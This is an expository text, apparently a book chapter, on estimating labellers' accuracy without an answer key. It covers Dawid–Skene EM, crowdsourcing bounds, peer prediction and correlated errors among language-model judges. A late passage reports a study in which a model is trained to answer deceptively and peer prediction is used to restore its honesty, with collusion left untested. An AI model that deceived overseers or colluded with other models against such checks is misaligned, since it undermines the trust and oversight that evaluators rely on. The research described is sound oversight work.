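The three-labeller formula assumes two classes and one error rate per labeller. But doctors often choose among more than two diagnoses, and may make one mistake much more often than another. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) presents a more general model for medical records, where several clinicians may describe the same patient and nobody knows the correct description.

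The Dawid–Skene model gives each labeller a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each possible report. If the classes are "healthy", "sprain" and "fracture", one doctor's row for sprains might be 10%, 70% and 20%. This doctor calls a fifth of all sprains fractures. The model also has a share π(k) for each class k. Write θⱼ(k, l) for the probability that labeller j reports l when the true class is k. If the labellers are conditionally independent, the probability of the reports l₁, l₂, … on one item is

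Σₖ π(k) × θ₁(k, l₁) × θ₂(k, l₂) × …

Multiplying this over all items gives the probability of the whole dataset. The user looks for the class shares and confusion matrices that maximize that probability.

A user who knew the true labels could count each labeller's mistakes, and one who knew the confusion matrices could use Bayes' rule to find the likely label of each item. When neither is known, expectation–maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

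1. In the E-step, the current error rates give each item a probability for every class. The probability of class k is proportional to its term in the sum above.
2. In the M-step, these probabilities give new error rates. To find how often a doctor calls sprains fractures, add up the sprain probabilities of the items that the doctor called fractures, and divide by the sum of the sprain probabilities of all items the doctor labelled. The class shares are the average probabilities over all items.

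For example, on 100 typical items, the three labellers from earlier all agree on 36. The first is the odd one out on 18, the second on 20 and the third on 26. The next table shows the two-class form of EM, with one error rate per labeller, starting with the majority vote treated as the truth.

| Stage | First labeller | Second labeller | Third labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 82.0% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
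| After one round | 78.2% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| After five rounds | 76.7% | 72.4% | 61.1% |
| Eventual result | 80.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Agreement with the majority overstates every labeller's accuracy, because each labeller's own vote helps decide the majority. EM corrects this but takes dozens more rounds to get close to the final figures. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates.

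EM is less reliable if the starting guess is bad. Each round makes the observed labels more probable, but EM can stop at a solution that is better than those close to it but not the best overall. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) find a good starting point with a version of the three-labeller calculation. They divide the workers into three groups, average the labels within each group, and estimate each group's confusion matrix from how the averages vary together. They prove that, under mild conditions, one round of EM from this starting point is enough to reach nearly the best possible error rate.

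Zhang and colleagues' method also has to match the recovered columns to the class names. With three classes there are six possible matchings, and the labels fit all six equally well. They choose between them by assuming that, averaged over each group of workers, the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one. This is the better-than-chance assumption for several classes, and it allows individual workers to be worse than chance.

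Software for the model may make a similar assumption by default. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) present a package and demonstrate it on anaesthetists' ratings of patients and dentists' ratings of teeth. They prefer a Bayesian version of Dawid–Skene because EM often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1, and few raters are infallible. Their default prior is equivalent to about eight earlier ratings per class, with the rater right 60% of the time. They warn that this would be too optimistic for a task with a hundred classes.

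### How many items the comparison needs

The formula for c₁² uses exact agreement rates, but a user has to estimate them from a sample. With n items, chance variation in each average product is about 1/√n. With 100 items, the variation is about 0.1, which is larger than the smallest product in the example, so the user could not be sure of that product's sign. With 10,000 items, the standard error of the first labeller's estimated accuracy is about two percentage points. The user could get the same precision by checking the labeller against slightly fewer than 400 trusted labels.

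Bonald and Combes prove limits that apply to any method. Suppose there are w labellers, each of whom answers a random share s of the questions, and the user wants to know every labeller's c to within ε. The number of items the user needs then grows in proportion to the larger of

1/(s²a⁴ε²) and w/(s²a²b²),

each multiplied by a logarithm that depends on how small a probability of failure the user will accept.

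The quantity a measures how informative the best three labellers are. For each labeller, we leave that labeller out and find the largest value of √|cᵢcⱼ| among pairs of the others, and a is the smallest of these values. In the example, leaving out the first labeller gives the smallest value, √0.08 ≈ 0.28. A good labeller is hard to grade when everyone else is nearly guessing. Halving a multiplies the first expression by 16.

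The quantity b, the sum of all the values of c, determines how hard it is to choose the sign. Halving b multiplies the second expression by four. In the hardest cases that Bonald and Combes construct, two good labellers consistently contradict two others, while everyone else does slightly better than chance. The four strong labellers show that one pair is reliable and the other reversed, but only the weak signal from the rest of the crowd shows which pair is reliable.

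The factor s² arises because two labellers who each answer a tenth of the questions will both have answered only about a hundredth of them. Bonald and Combes also give an algorithm, based on the three-labeller formula, that reaches these limits up to constant factors and a term that grows with the logarithm of w. The constants are too loose to set a budget, but the exponents indicate that replacing a few weak labellers usually helps more than adding items.

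### Finding the good workers in a poor crowd

A crowdsourcing platform may supply hundreds of workers, many of whom click at random to collect their fee. A majority vote gives these workers the same weight as everyone else. Suppose 10 perfect labellers and 990 coin-tossers vote on an item. The coin-tossers' margin is typically about 31 votes either way, so the ten correct votes make the majority right only about 62% of the time. A user who could identify the ten could use only their votes and always be right. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a similar case where most of the crowd is guessing. As that crowd grows, the majority vote does not converge on the truth, but the error of the Dawid–Skene estimator falls exponentially.

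Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, calculate how many labels per item such a crowd requires. They measure its quality by q, the average of c² over all workers. If a share of the workers are perfect and the rest toss coins, q is simply the share who are perfect. To reduce the error rate to ε, the user needs a number of labels per item proportional to

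(1/q) ln(1/ε).

A majority vote can need a number proportional to (1/q²) ln(1/ε).

Someone who knows which workers are perfect has to guess only when all of an item's labels come from coin-tossers. With ℓ labels per item, that happens with probability (1 − q)^ℓ, and half of the guesses are wrong. If q is 0.1, 38 labels per item bring the error below 1%, whereas a majority vote would need about 540.

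Karger and colleagues come within a constant factor of this ideal without knowing who is reliable. Their algorithm assigns items to workers at random, then alternates between two calculations, much as EM does. It scores each possible answer to an item by adding up the workers' labels, weighted by how reliable each worker seems. It then rates each worker by how well their labels match the scores on items other than the one being weighted, so that a label can't increase its own weight.

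The algorithm can rate workers only if each one labels enough items. If each item gets ℓ labels and each worker labels r items, the algorithm beats a majority vote when (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² exceeds 1. Below that point, more rounds of the algorithm make its answers worse. Karger and colleagues tested it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where 28 workers compared colours in 50 questions. Their estimate of q, 0.175, implied that the algorithm should overtake the majority vote at about five labels per question, but it did so at about eight.

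They also prove that, for the worst kind of crowd, choosing later questions based on earlier answers cannot improve on this growth rate if the user can never hire the same worker twice. Khetan and Oh later generalised this simple model and got a different result.

All of this requires the average worker to be right more than half the time. A crowd in which everyone is always wrong has q = 1, the same as a perfect crowd, and gives the same pattern of agreement. Karger and colleagues suggest the user could define the true label as whatever most of the crowd would choose. The assumption then holds automatically, but the user has replaced the original question with a survey of opinion. This may be reasonable for judging whether a picture suits children, but it doesn't help in finding out whether a bone is broken.

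On real data, the advantage over majority voting is less consistent than the theory implies. Bonald and Combes ran several methods on six public datasets with known true labels. The table gives the accuracy of the final labels for three of the methods. The Dawid–Skene results come from running ten rounds of EM from Zhang and colleagues' starting point.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Three-labeller method |
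|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 76% | 72% | 82% |
| Dog | 82% | 83% | 80% |
| Duchenne | 72% | 70% | 74% |
| RTE | 90% | 84% | 62% |
| Temp | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Web | 86% | 94% | 97% |

The estimated weights helped greatly on Web, which had the most labels, and hurt badly on RTE. One of the other methods was only 11% accurate on RTE. Reversing its labels would have made it 89% accurate, nearly as good as the majority vote, so it had probably chosen the wrong sign. The data may also have violated the model's assumptions, for instance because some items were harder than others. With few labels per worker, a majority vote is often safer.

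### Agreeing witnesses

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the philosopher C. I. Lewis considered a similar question about unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence on its own, but the agreement can make the story very probable, because the witnesses would be unlikely to agree if it were false. For a yes/no question, a witness who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds of the reported answer by only 1.5. Ten such witnesses who independently agree multiply the odds by about 58, which raises an even chance to 98%.

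Lewis thought that the reports needed some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour disagreed in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), where he argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave the truth of their story as the only plausible explanation, even if no single report had any credibility. If he is right, a user could get reliable labels by combining enough labels that are worthless individually.

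Michael Huemer, in *Probability and Coherence Justification* (1997), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), replied with probability theory. A witness with no credibility is as likely to say yes when the answer is no as when it is yes. If the witnesses are conditionally independent, then

P(all say yes | yes is true) / P(all say yes | no is true) = 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 1,

so their agreement leaves the odds unchanged, however many of them there are. The same holds for labellers with c = 0.

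This argument is decisive if "no credibility" means the witnesses are known to be guessing. BonJour's view is more plausible when nobody knows how reliable they are. Huemer's own later paper, *Weak Bayesian Coherentism* (2007), derives a condition under which two sources with no individual credibility can support a claim by agreeing on it.

For example, suppose one of ten suspects is guilty, and two witnesses each name a suspect. There is a 10% chance that both witnesses are honest and know the culprit, and a 90% chance that both are liars who each name an innocent person at random. A single accusation provides no evidence, because the person named has a 10% chance of being guilty, the same as before. Two honest witnesses always name the same person, while two liars do so one time in nine. The probability of honest agreement is therefore 0.1 and the probability of lying agreement is 0.9/9,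 also 0.1, so a suspect named by both witnesses is 50% likely to be guilty. If a third witness, honest or lying like the other two, named the same suspect, this would rise to 90%.

The example does not contradict Huemer and Olsson's calculation, because these witnesses are not independent in the sense the calculation requires. They are independent only for someone who knows whether they are honest. For everyone else, learning that one witness told the truth makes it more likely that the other did too.

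Agreement is evidence only if the listener already knows that witnesses may be honest and that liars do not coordinate. If the liars had settled on a name in advance, they would always agree, and the suspect's probability of guilt would stay at 10%. The number of possible answers also matters. With only two suspects, a single accusation provides no evidence if honesty and lying are equally likely. A second matching accusation would not help, because two liars would both name the one innocent person and so agree as often as honest witnesses do. The probability would stay at 50%.

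Agreement over many yes/no questions can reveal who is guessing. Karger and colleagues use this in a scheme for a crowd in which some workers are always right and the rest answer at random. The user gives the same batch of questions to one new worker after another until two of them return identical answers, then accepts those answers. With a batch of 100 questions, two workers answering at random would match on every question about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The scheme needs no trusted labels, but the user must know that the crowd contains only these two kinds of worker, because two workers who reversed every answer would also match. The scheme also fails if no worker in the crowd is always right.

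### Testing for inconsistency

The strong conclusions of the methods so far depend on strong assumptions about how the labellers' errors are related. Without those assumptions, disagreement still sets a lower bound on the labellers' error rates. If two labellers give different answers to the same item, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share d of the items, their error rates therefore add up to at least d, and at least one labeller has an error rate of d/2 or more. This holds even if the labellers copy each other or choose their errors deliberately.

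*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm for language models that grade other models. The user sets a minimum standard, such as at least 50% accuracy on each class. For every possible split of the true labels among the classes, the alarm checks whether all the judges could have met the standard, given the labels they reported. If they couldn't have under any split, at least one judge has failed to meet it.

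He illustrates it with 25 pairs of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. The two judges, GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors, label each pair "a is better", "b is better" or "tie". They disagree on nine pairs, so at least one of them made five or more errors and is at most 80% accurate. A user who required both to be 85% accurate would know that at least one had fallen short.

Corrada-Emmanuel makes a different claim, that the labels prove at least one judge is less than 50% accurate on some class. His counts do not support it. The judges agree on three a's, ten b's and three ties, and we can suppose all of these are correct. The table gives one possible set of true labels for the other nine pairs.

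| GPT-4's label | Benchmark authors' label | Number of pairs | Possible true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 2 | both a |
| tie | a | 1 | a |
| tie | b | 6 | four b, two ties |

GPT-4 would then be right on 5 of 6 a's, 10 of 14 b's and all 5 ties, and the authors on 4 of 6 a's, all 14 b's and 3 of 5 ties. Both would meet the standard, so the alarm should not go off. Judged against the votes of human experts, both did fall short. GPT-4 was right on one of four a's, and the authors on one of seven ties. But the labels alone do not prove this. The example is mistaken, though the logic of the alarm is still valid.

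How much the alarm can detect depends on the detail it uses. Suppose two judges label the same 20 items, and each labels ten "a" and ten "tie", but they never agree. Their totals are identical, so an alarm that uses only totals would miss the disagreement. An alarm that compares the labels item by item would show that the judges made at least 20 errors between them, so they cannot both be more than 50% accurate.

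The alarm cannot identify which judge has failed, because that depends on the true labels, which the user doesn't have. It also cannot confirm that a judge is good, since two judges who agree on every item of a yes/no task may both be right every time or both be wrong every time. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) describes this as the difference between consistency, which a user can check without an answer key, and soundness, which requires one to check.

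An answer key helps only if it is correct. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that the alarm can treat a proposed key as one more judge. If two judges pass the test together but fail once the user adds the key, either the judges or the key may be wrong, and the user cannot tell which by logic alone.

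## Shared errors and rewards for agreement

Conditional independence fails when labellers have learned the same mistake from the same source. It also fails when they have a reason to agree with each other, for instance because the user pays them to agree.

### What correlation does to a vote

Score each labeller 1 on an item if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Over many items, this score has a variance of η(1 − η). Suppose every pair of labellers has the same error correlation ρ, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong together. The share of n labellers who are wrong about an item then has variance

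(η(1 − η)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Without correlation, the second factor would be 1. For the variance of their average, n labellers are therefore worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Statisticians call this Kish's formula, after the author of a 1965 book on survey sampling.

| Error correlation ρ | Worth of 3 labellers | Worth of 10 | Worth of 100 | Upper limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
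| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Ten labellers whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more labellers can't raise that figure above two. This correlation would arise if ten labellers, each wrong 30% of the time, copied one web page for half of the items and judged the other half independently. When all ten agreed, they would be right only 71% of the time, because nearly all their unanimous answers would come from the web page. If they had judged every item independently, a unanimous answer would be right 99.98% of the time.

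*Odds Law* (2026), a paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, considers voters whose errors are independent once everything they have in common is fixed. As the crowd grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of items on which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Two crowds with the same correlation can therefore have very different error rates, so the formula does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

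Suppose each member of one crowd is right 85% of the time on half of the items and 55% of the time on the rest, while each member of a second crowd is right 75% of the time on nine tenths of the items and 25% of the time on the last tenth. Both crowds have an average accuracy of 70% and an error correlation of about 0.11. With enough voters, the first crowd's majority vote is right on virtually every item, but the second crowd's is still wrong on about a tenth of them, however many people vote.

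### Agreement on the wrong thing

Four labellers who follow the same faulty source can pass the consistency test described in the previous section. The three-labeller formula behind that test works because multiplying two labels cancels the true label Y. When all the labellers copy one source, the multiplication cancels the source's answer instead, and the result depends only on how accurately they copy it.

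Suppose each labeller copies the source correctly 90% of the time, with independent slips. Every pair then agrees on 82% of the items, and the three-labeller formula estimates each labeller's accuracy at 90%. Every trio gives the same estimate, so the test does not reveal a problem. But the labellers' real accuracy is 66% if the source is right about 70% of the items, and 50% if the source is unrelated to the truth. The agreement rates are the same in both cases, so collecting more items only gives a more precise estimate of how well the labellers copy.

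Adding a good labeller doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the source is 70% accurate, and a fifth person judges the items independently with 95% accuracy. The formula estimates this person's accuracy at 68% and still puts the four copyists at 90%. The best labeller appears to be the worst, and all the agreement rates are consistent with these estimates. The user needs some information about Y or the source to find the mistake.

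### Della Penna and Reid's impossibility result

Labellers may also share an error on purpose. Suppose a professor has teaching assistants grade exams, grades none herself, and rewards the assistants who agree most with the others. An assistant who expects the rest to give high marks for neat handwriting has a reason to do the same, even if he knows the subject well.

Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, model this situation as a game. Each item has a true label Y and two signals that labellers may see:

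- an informative signal S, with I(Y; S) > 0;
- a "prejudice" U, such as the handwriting, with I(Y; U) = 0.

Informed labellers see both S and the prejudice, while uninformed labellers see only the prejudice. A mechanism is any rule that uses the reported labels to list the labellers it classes as informed. Every labeller wants to be on the list, because people on it keep getting work. Any labeller can report the prejudice or pick a label at random, with probabilities that match how common each true label is, and informed labellers can also report S honestly.

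The result covers mechanisms that succeed when most labellers are informed and honest and the uninformed ones pick at random. According to Della Penna and Reid, every algorithm in the literature at the time met this condition. The game has three equilibria, in which no labeller can gain by changing strategy alone.

1. Everyone picks at random. No report is then more likely than another to match the rest, so nobody has a reason to change. This equilibrium is fragile, because two labellers who switch to the prejudice together give everyone else a reason to follow them.
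2. Informed labellers are honest and uninformed ones pick at random. The mechanism works as its designer intended.
3. Everyone reports the prejudice. An informed assistant who graded the content would agree with the others less often, and so would look uninformed.

The impossibility proof compares two situations. In the first, all labellers are informed and honest, so a successful mechanism must put all of them on the list. In the second, all labellers report the prejudice, which has the same distribution as the honest reports in the first. Because the mechanism uses only the reports, one that accepts everyone in the first situation also accepts everyone in the second, where it should not.

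The formal model has a flaw here, because it draws a separate prejudice for each labeller. Two assistants' prejudices would then match no more often on the same exam than on two different exams, whereas honest grades would match more often on the same exam. A mechanism with many exams could therefore tell honest grading from grading by prejudice. The proof works if everyone sees the same prejudice on a given item, as with handwriting. This is also true of Della Penna and Reid's other example, in which translators expect each other to pick the word that sounds most like the original.

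Trusted labels remove the problem because they depend on Y. If the two classes are equally common, a labeller who follows the prejudice matches a trusted label half the time, and matches all ten out of ten about once in a thousand. Once the mechanism has identified whether one labeller is honest or prejudiced, it can assess others by comparing labels on the items they share, and can work through the whole crowd this way if enough items overlap. Della Penna and Reid conclude that informed labellers then do best by being honest, whatever the others do.

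Knowing what the prejudice is also helps. A professor who suspects that handwriting matters can rate the handwriting on a few exams herself and see which graders' scores follow it. But she can only catch prejudices she has thought of.

The theorem shows that a bad equilibrium exists, but not that labellers will end up in it. Della Penna and Reid leave that open, though they conjecture that labellers are more likely to settle on whichever signal is more predictable. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) describe the experimental evidence as mixed, with people reporting honestly in some studies and coordinating on uninformative answers in another. The theorem also assumes that labellers care how the mechanism classes them, so it matters less for a volunteer with nothing to gain, or for a language model that nobody trains on its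 agreement with others.

### Paying for more than agreement

Economists who study mechanism design look for rules under which self-interested people do what the designer wants. Several of their proposals are meant to reward honest labelling without using any trusted labels.

**Peer prediction**, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays a labeller according to how well their report predicts someone else's. Suppose half of all essays deserve to pass, and two graders are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If both are honest, they agree on 68% of the essays. A "pass" from one grader therefore raises the probability of a "pass" from the other from 50% to 68%. One version of the rule pays the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, for whatever the other grader actually reports:

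- log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.44 if the two grades match;
- log₂(0.32/0.5) = −0.64 if they don't.

An honest grader earns 0.10 on average if the other is honest, and one who reverses every grade loses 0.30. But if both always write "pass", they match every time and earn 0.44 per essay, more than four times the reward for honest work. The user must also know the 50% and the 68% in advance, which requires knowing how honest reports are distributed.

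**Bayesian truth serum**, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids the need for this knowledge by asking labellers both for their own answers and for predictions of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 60% of a crowd says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and expects 90% to say so. The other 40% know that it is Canberra but expect 70% to say Sydney. The average prediction is then 82% for Sydney and 18% for Canberra. Canberra is the surprisingly popular answer because 40% choose it.

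This method can detect a shared error without trusted labels, but only if some people know both the right answer and the common mistake. If everyone thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, the correct answer would not be more common than people predicted, and the method would miss the error. Prelec's version also assumes that labellers start from the same beliefs, and its guarantee requires an unlimited number of them. Later versions work with as few as three.

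**Multi-task mechanisms** compare labellers over many items. One rule pays 1 if two people's labels on the same item match, then subtracts the rate at which their labels on different items match. The user doesn't need to know any probabilities beforehand, but labellers must judge several similar items and treat them all the same way. The table shows what the two essay graders would earn.

| What both graders do | Matches on the same essay | Matches on different essays | Average payment |
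|---|---|---|---|
| Always write "pass" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Grade the content | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Pass the essays with neat handwriting | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

This rule removes the reward for always writing "pass", but if half of the essays are neat, grading by handwriting earns nearly three times the reward of honest grading. A grader who switches to grading the content while the other still grades by handwriting gets no reward.

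The data-processing inequality explains the difference. With honest reports, the average payment under the logarithmic rule equals the mutual information between the two graders' reports. If graders see only the essay's content, distorting their grades cannot increase that information. Handwriting is a second signal, and two graders can share more information about it than about the essay's quality.

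### When spot checks do better

Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. They consider "universal" mechanisms, which need no information about how the signals are distributed and work for any group of three or more. Under any such mechanism, if labellers could report either of two signals honestly in equilibrium, one signal must pay at least as well as the other. If that is the signal labellers can see at a glance, they have no reason to prefer the one the user wants, and if the useful signal takes effort to obtain, they are all better off reporting the easier one, even when the payments are equal.

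They propose spot checks instead. With probability p, a trusted grader also marks the essay, and the user pays for agreement with that mark. Otherwise, the user pays a fixed amount regardless of the report.

Suppose the trusted grader is always right, and the user subtracts chance agreement as before. On a checked essay, an honest grader earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 on average, and one who follows the handwriting earns nothing. If careful grading takes effort worth 0.06 per essay and the user checks a fraction p of the essays, honesty is worthwhile when 0.3p exceeds 0.06, so the user must check more than 20% of them. This threshold is the same whatever the other graders do.

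Using the multi-task rule on the unchecked essays makes the checks less effective. If everyone is honest, each grader earns 0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.06, and if everyone uses handwriting, each earns 0.5(1 − p). Graders therefore earn more when all are honest only if the user checks more than 61% of the essays. The user would have to check 70% to make it worthwhile for one grader to switch to honesty while the others keep using handwriting, because the checks must make up for the payment that grader loses by no longer agreeing with the others.

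The numbers in this example are illustrative, but Gao and colleagues prove that the same ordering holds under mild conditions for every universal mechanism they knew of. They also report that a peer-grading system based on spot checks worked well over three years in a large class.

Gao and colleagues' comparison sets a demanding standard for peer prediction, because honesty must be at least as rewarding for everyone as any other equilibrium. If labellers would settle on honesty anyway, or don't share a signal they can observe with little effort, peer prediction may need no trusted labels. They also assume that the user doesn't care about the total reward, which is reasonable for course marks but less so for money.

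### How often language models make the same mistakes

People who label data with language models often ask several and take a vote, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

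| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM, from Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even after allowing for those similarities. Some of this agreement must come from wrong options that seem plausible to any labeller. This is still a problem for a user who counts votes, because such options violate conditional independence as much as shared training data does.

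These percentages do not belong in Kish's formula because they are not values of ρ. They measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers are always the same.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity between models in a way that adjusts for their accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes/no questions would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account.

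Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the increase. They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the judged model's accuracy. They did not establish a cause, and they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. Their 130 models came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two findings are not fully independent.

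Two papers measure ρ itself. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as the truth. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Their frontier models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies.

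| Judges | Number | Average ρ | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Using different companies' models helped little. Kohli's most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (ρ = 0.60). Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel's worth to 1.9, as did asking the models to reason step by step. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a frontier model and a small open model had an average correlation of only 0.07, which is why the mixed panel does best in the last column.

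Shared errors can be rare even when the correlation between models' errors is high. The three frontier models in the table were right about 92% of the time, so with ρ = 0.56 a typical pair was wrong together on about 5% of items. Two of the small open models were right about 66% of the time and had a correlation of only 0.2, but they were wrong together on about 16% of items.

Measurements like these also depend on the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, sometimes with the same answer. This could mean that the models share a misconception or that the key is wrong. Suppose three judges are each right 96% of the time, with independent errors, and the key is wrong on 4% of items. Measured against that key, the judges would appear to be 92% accurate and to have an error correlation of 0.46.

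Hossain and colleagues' figure of 0.56 may therefore be too high. When they flipped up to 10% of the key at random, the correlation among the small open models hardly changed, but those models make so many errors that a few mistakes in the key matter little. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because language models had helped produce some of its reference labels. His own key has a different weakness, since people often disagreed about the items. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to 2.7 independent judges instead of 2.2.

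### Voting and peer prediction among models

Kohli compared the panel's majority vote with the Dawid–Skene model, with the best single judge, and with a simulation in which the judges had the same error rates but voted independently. The last row uses the original RewardBench.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Simulated independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
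| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. A model that assumes the judges make errors independently predicts about 0.02%.

A user needs trusted labels to identify the best judge, so comparing the vote with that judge is a little unfair to voting. On MNLI, the vote was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the average judge, which was 67.5% accurate. Someone with no trusted labels would still do better using the vote than picking a judge at random.

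*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions. A vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the user would need to know which model to believe.

Asking one model repeatedly has the same problem. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones. The paper also reports that giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, did not fix the problem.

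More elaborate methods may recover some of the information that a majority vote loses. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the idea of surprisingly popular answers to language models. It uses correlations between the models' answers in place of people's predictions of each other's answers, and reports consistent improvements over majority voting. These correlations come only from the models' answers, so they would not reveal a mistake that all the models share.

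In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested peer prediction on language models with the logarithmic rule. A separate model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another model's answer. The model that gave the other answer is scored by the increase in the logarithm of that probability. They prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, and the highest-scoring one, if all the models share the same prior beliefs. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large and varied groups.

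In one experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. Training it afterwards to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using questions from 85 subjects and no answer key, restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. In other tests, direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

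These results are encouraging for catching one deceptive model among honest ones. But the training answers came from four copies of the same model, only one of which was instructed to deceive. Qiu and colleagues prove their theorems for a model that deceives on its own, and they leave collusion to further research. The experiment also does not test for a shared bias. If the honest copies all make the same mistake, an answer that repeats it helps the expert predict their answers and earns a higher score.

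## Hostile labellers and a small set of trusted labels

A hostile labeller wants the user's results to be wrong. This aim differs from that of a grader who wants to be paid, or of the labellers in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), who misreport their preferences to steer a model towards their own goals. Someone sabotaging a spam filter, for example, will put the errors where they do the most damage.

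### Errors chosen to mislead

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study a worst case that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. Each time the learner requests an example, there is a fixed probability β that an adversary chooses both the item and its label. The adversary knows the true rule, how often each kind of item occurs and the learner's internal state, and it has unlimited computing power.

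Random errors only made learning slower for Angluin and Laird's customs official, but malicious errors limit the accuracy itself. Kearns and Li prove that no method can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches

ε/(1 + ε).

For 90% accuracy, the malicious share must therefore be below about 9%.

Suppose a user is learning to recognise spam and requests examples of spam and ordinary mail separately. Lottery announcements are certainly spam and newsletters are certainly not. Either invoices from strangers are spam and job offers are ordinary, or the reverse. Whichever of these two is spam makes up a share ε of all spam, and the other makes up a share ε of all ordinary mail.

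If invoices are the real spam, the adversary supplies job offers whenever it gets to choose a "spam" example. Invoices then make up (1 − β)ε of the user's spam examples, and job offers make up β. If job offers are the real spam, the adversary supplies invoices, and the two shares swap. The shares are equal when β = (1 − β)ε, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, the user's spam examples are 9.1% invoices, 9.1% job offers and 81.8% lottery announcements in both cases. The adversary does the same with the ordinary mail. The examples then look the same whichever rule is true, so more of them cannot help the user. An adversary with a larger share can produce the same mix by behaving honestly some of the time.

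Kearns and Li also show that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is good enough if β is below ε/4 and the sample is large. The limit is therefore correct to within a constant factor.

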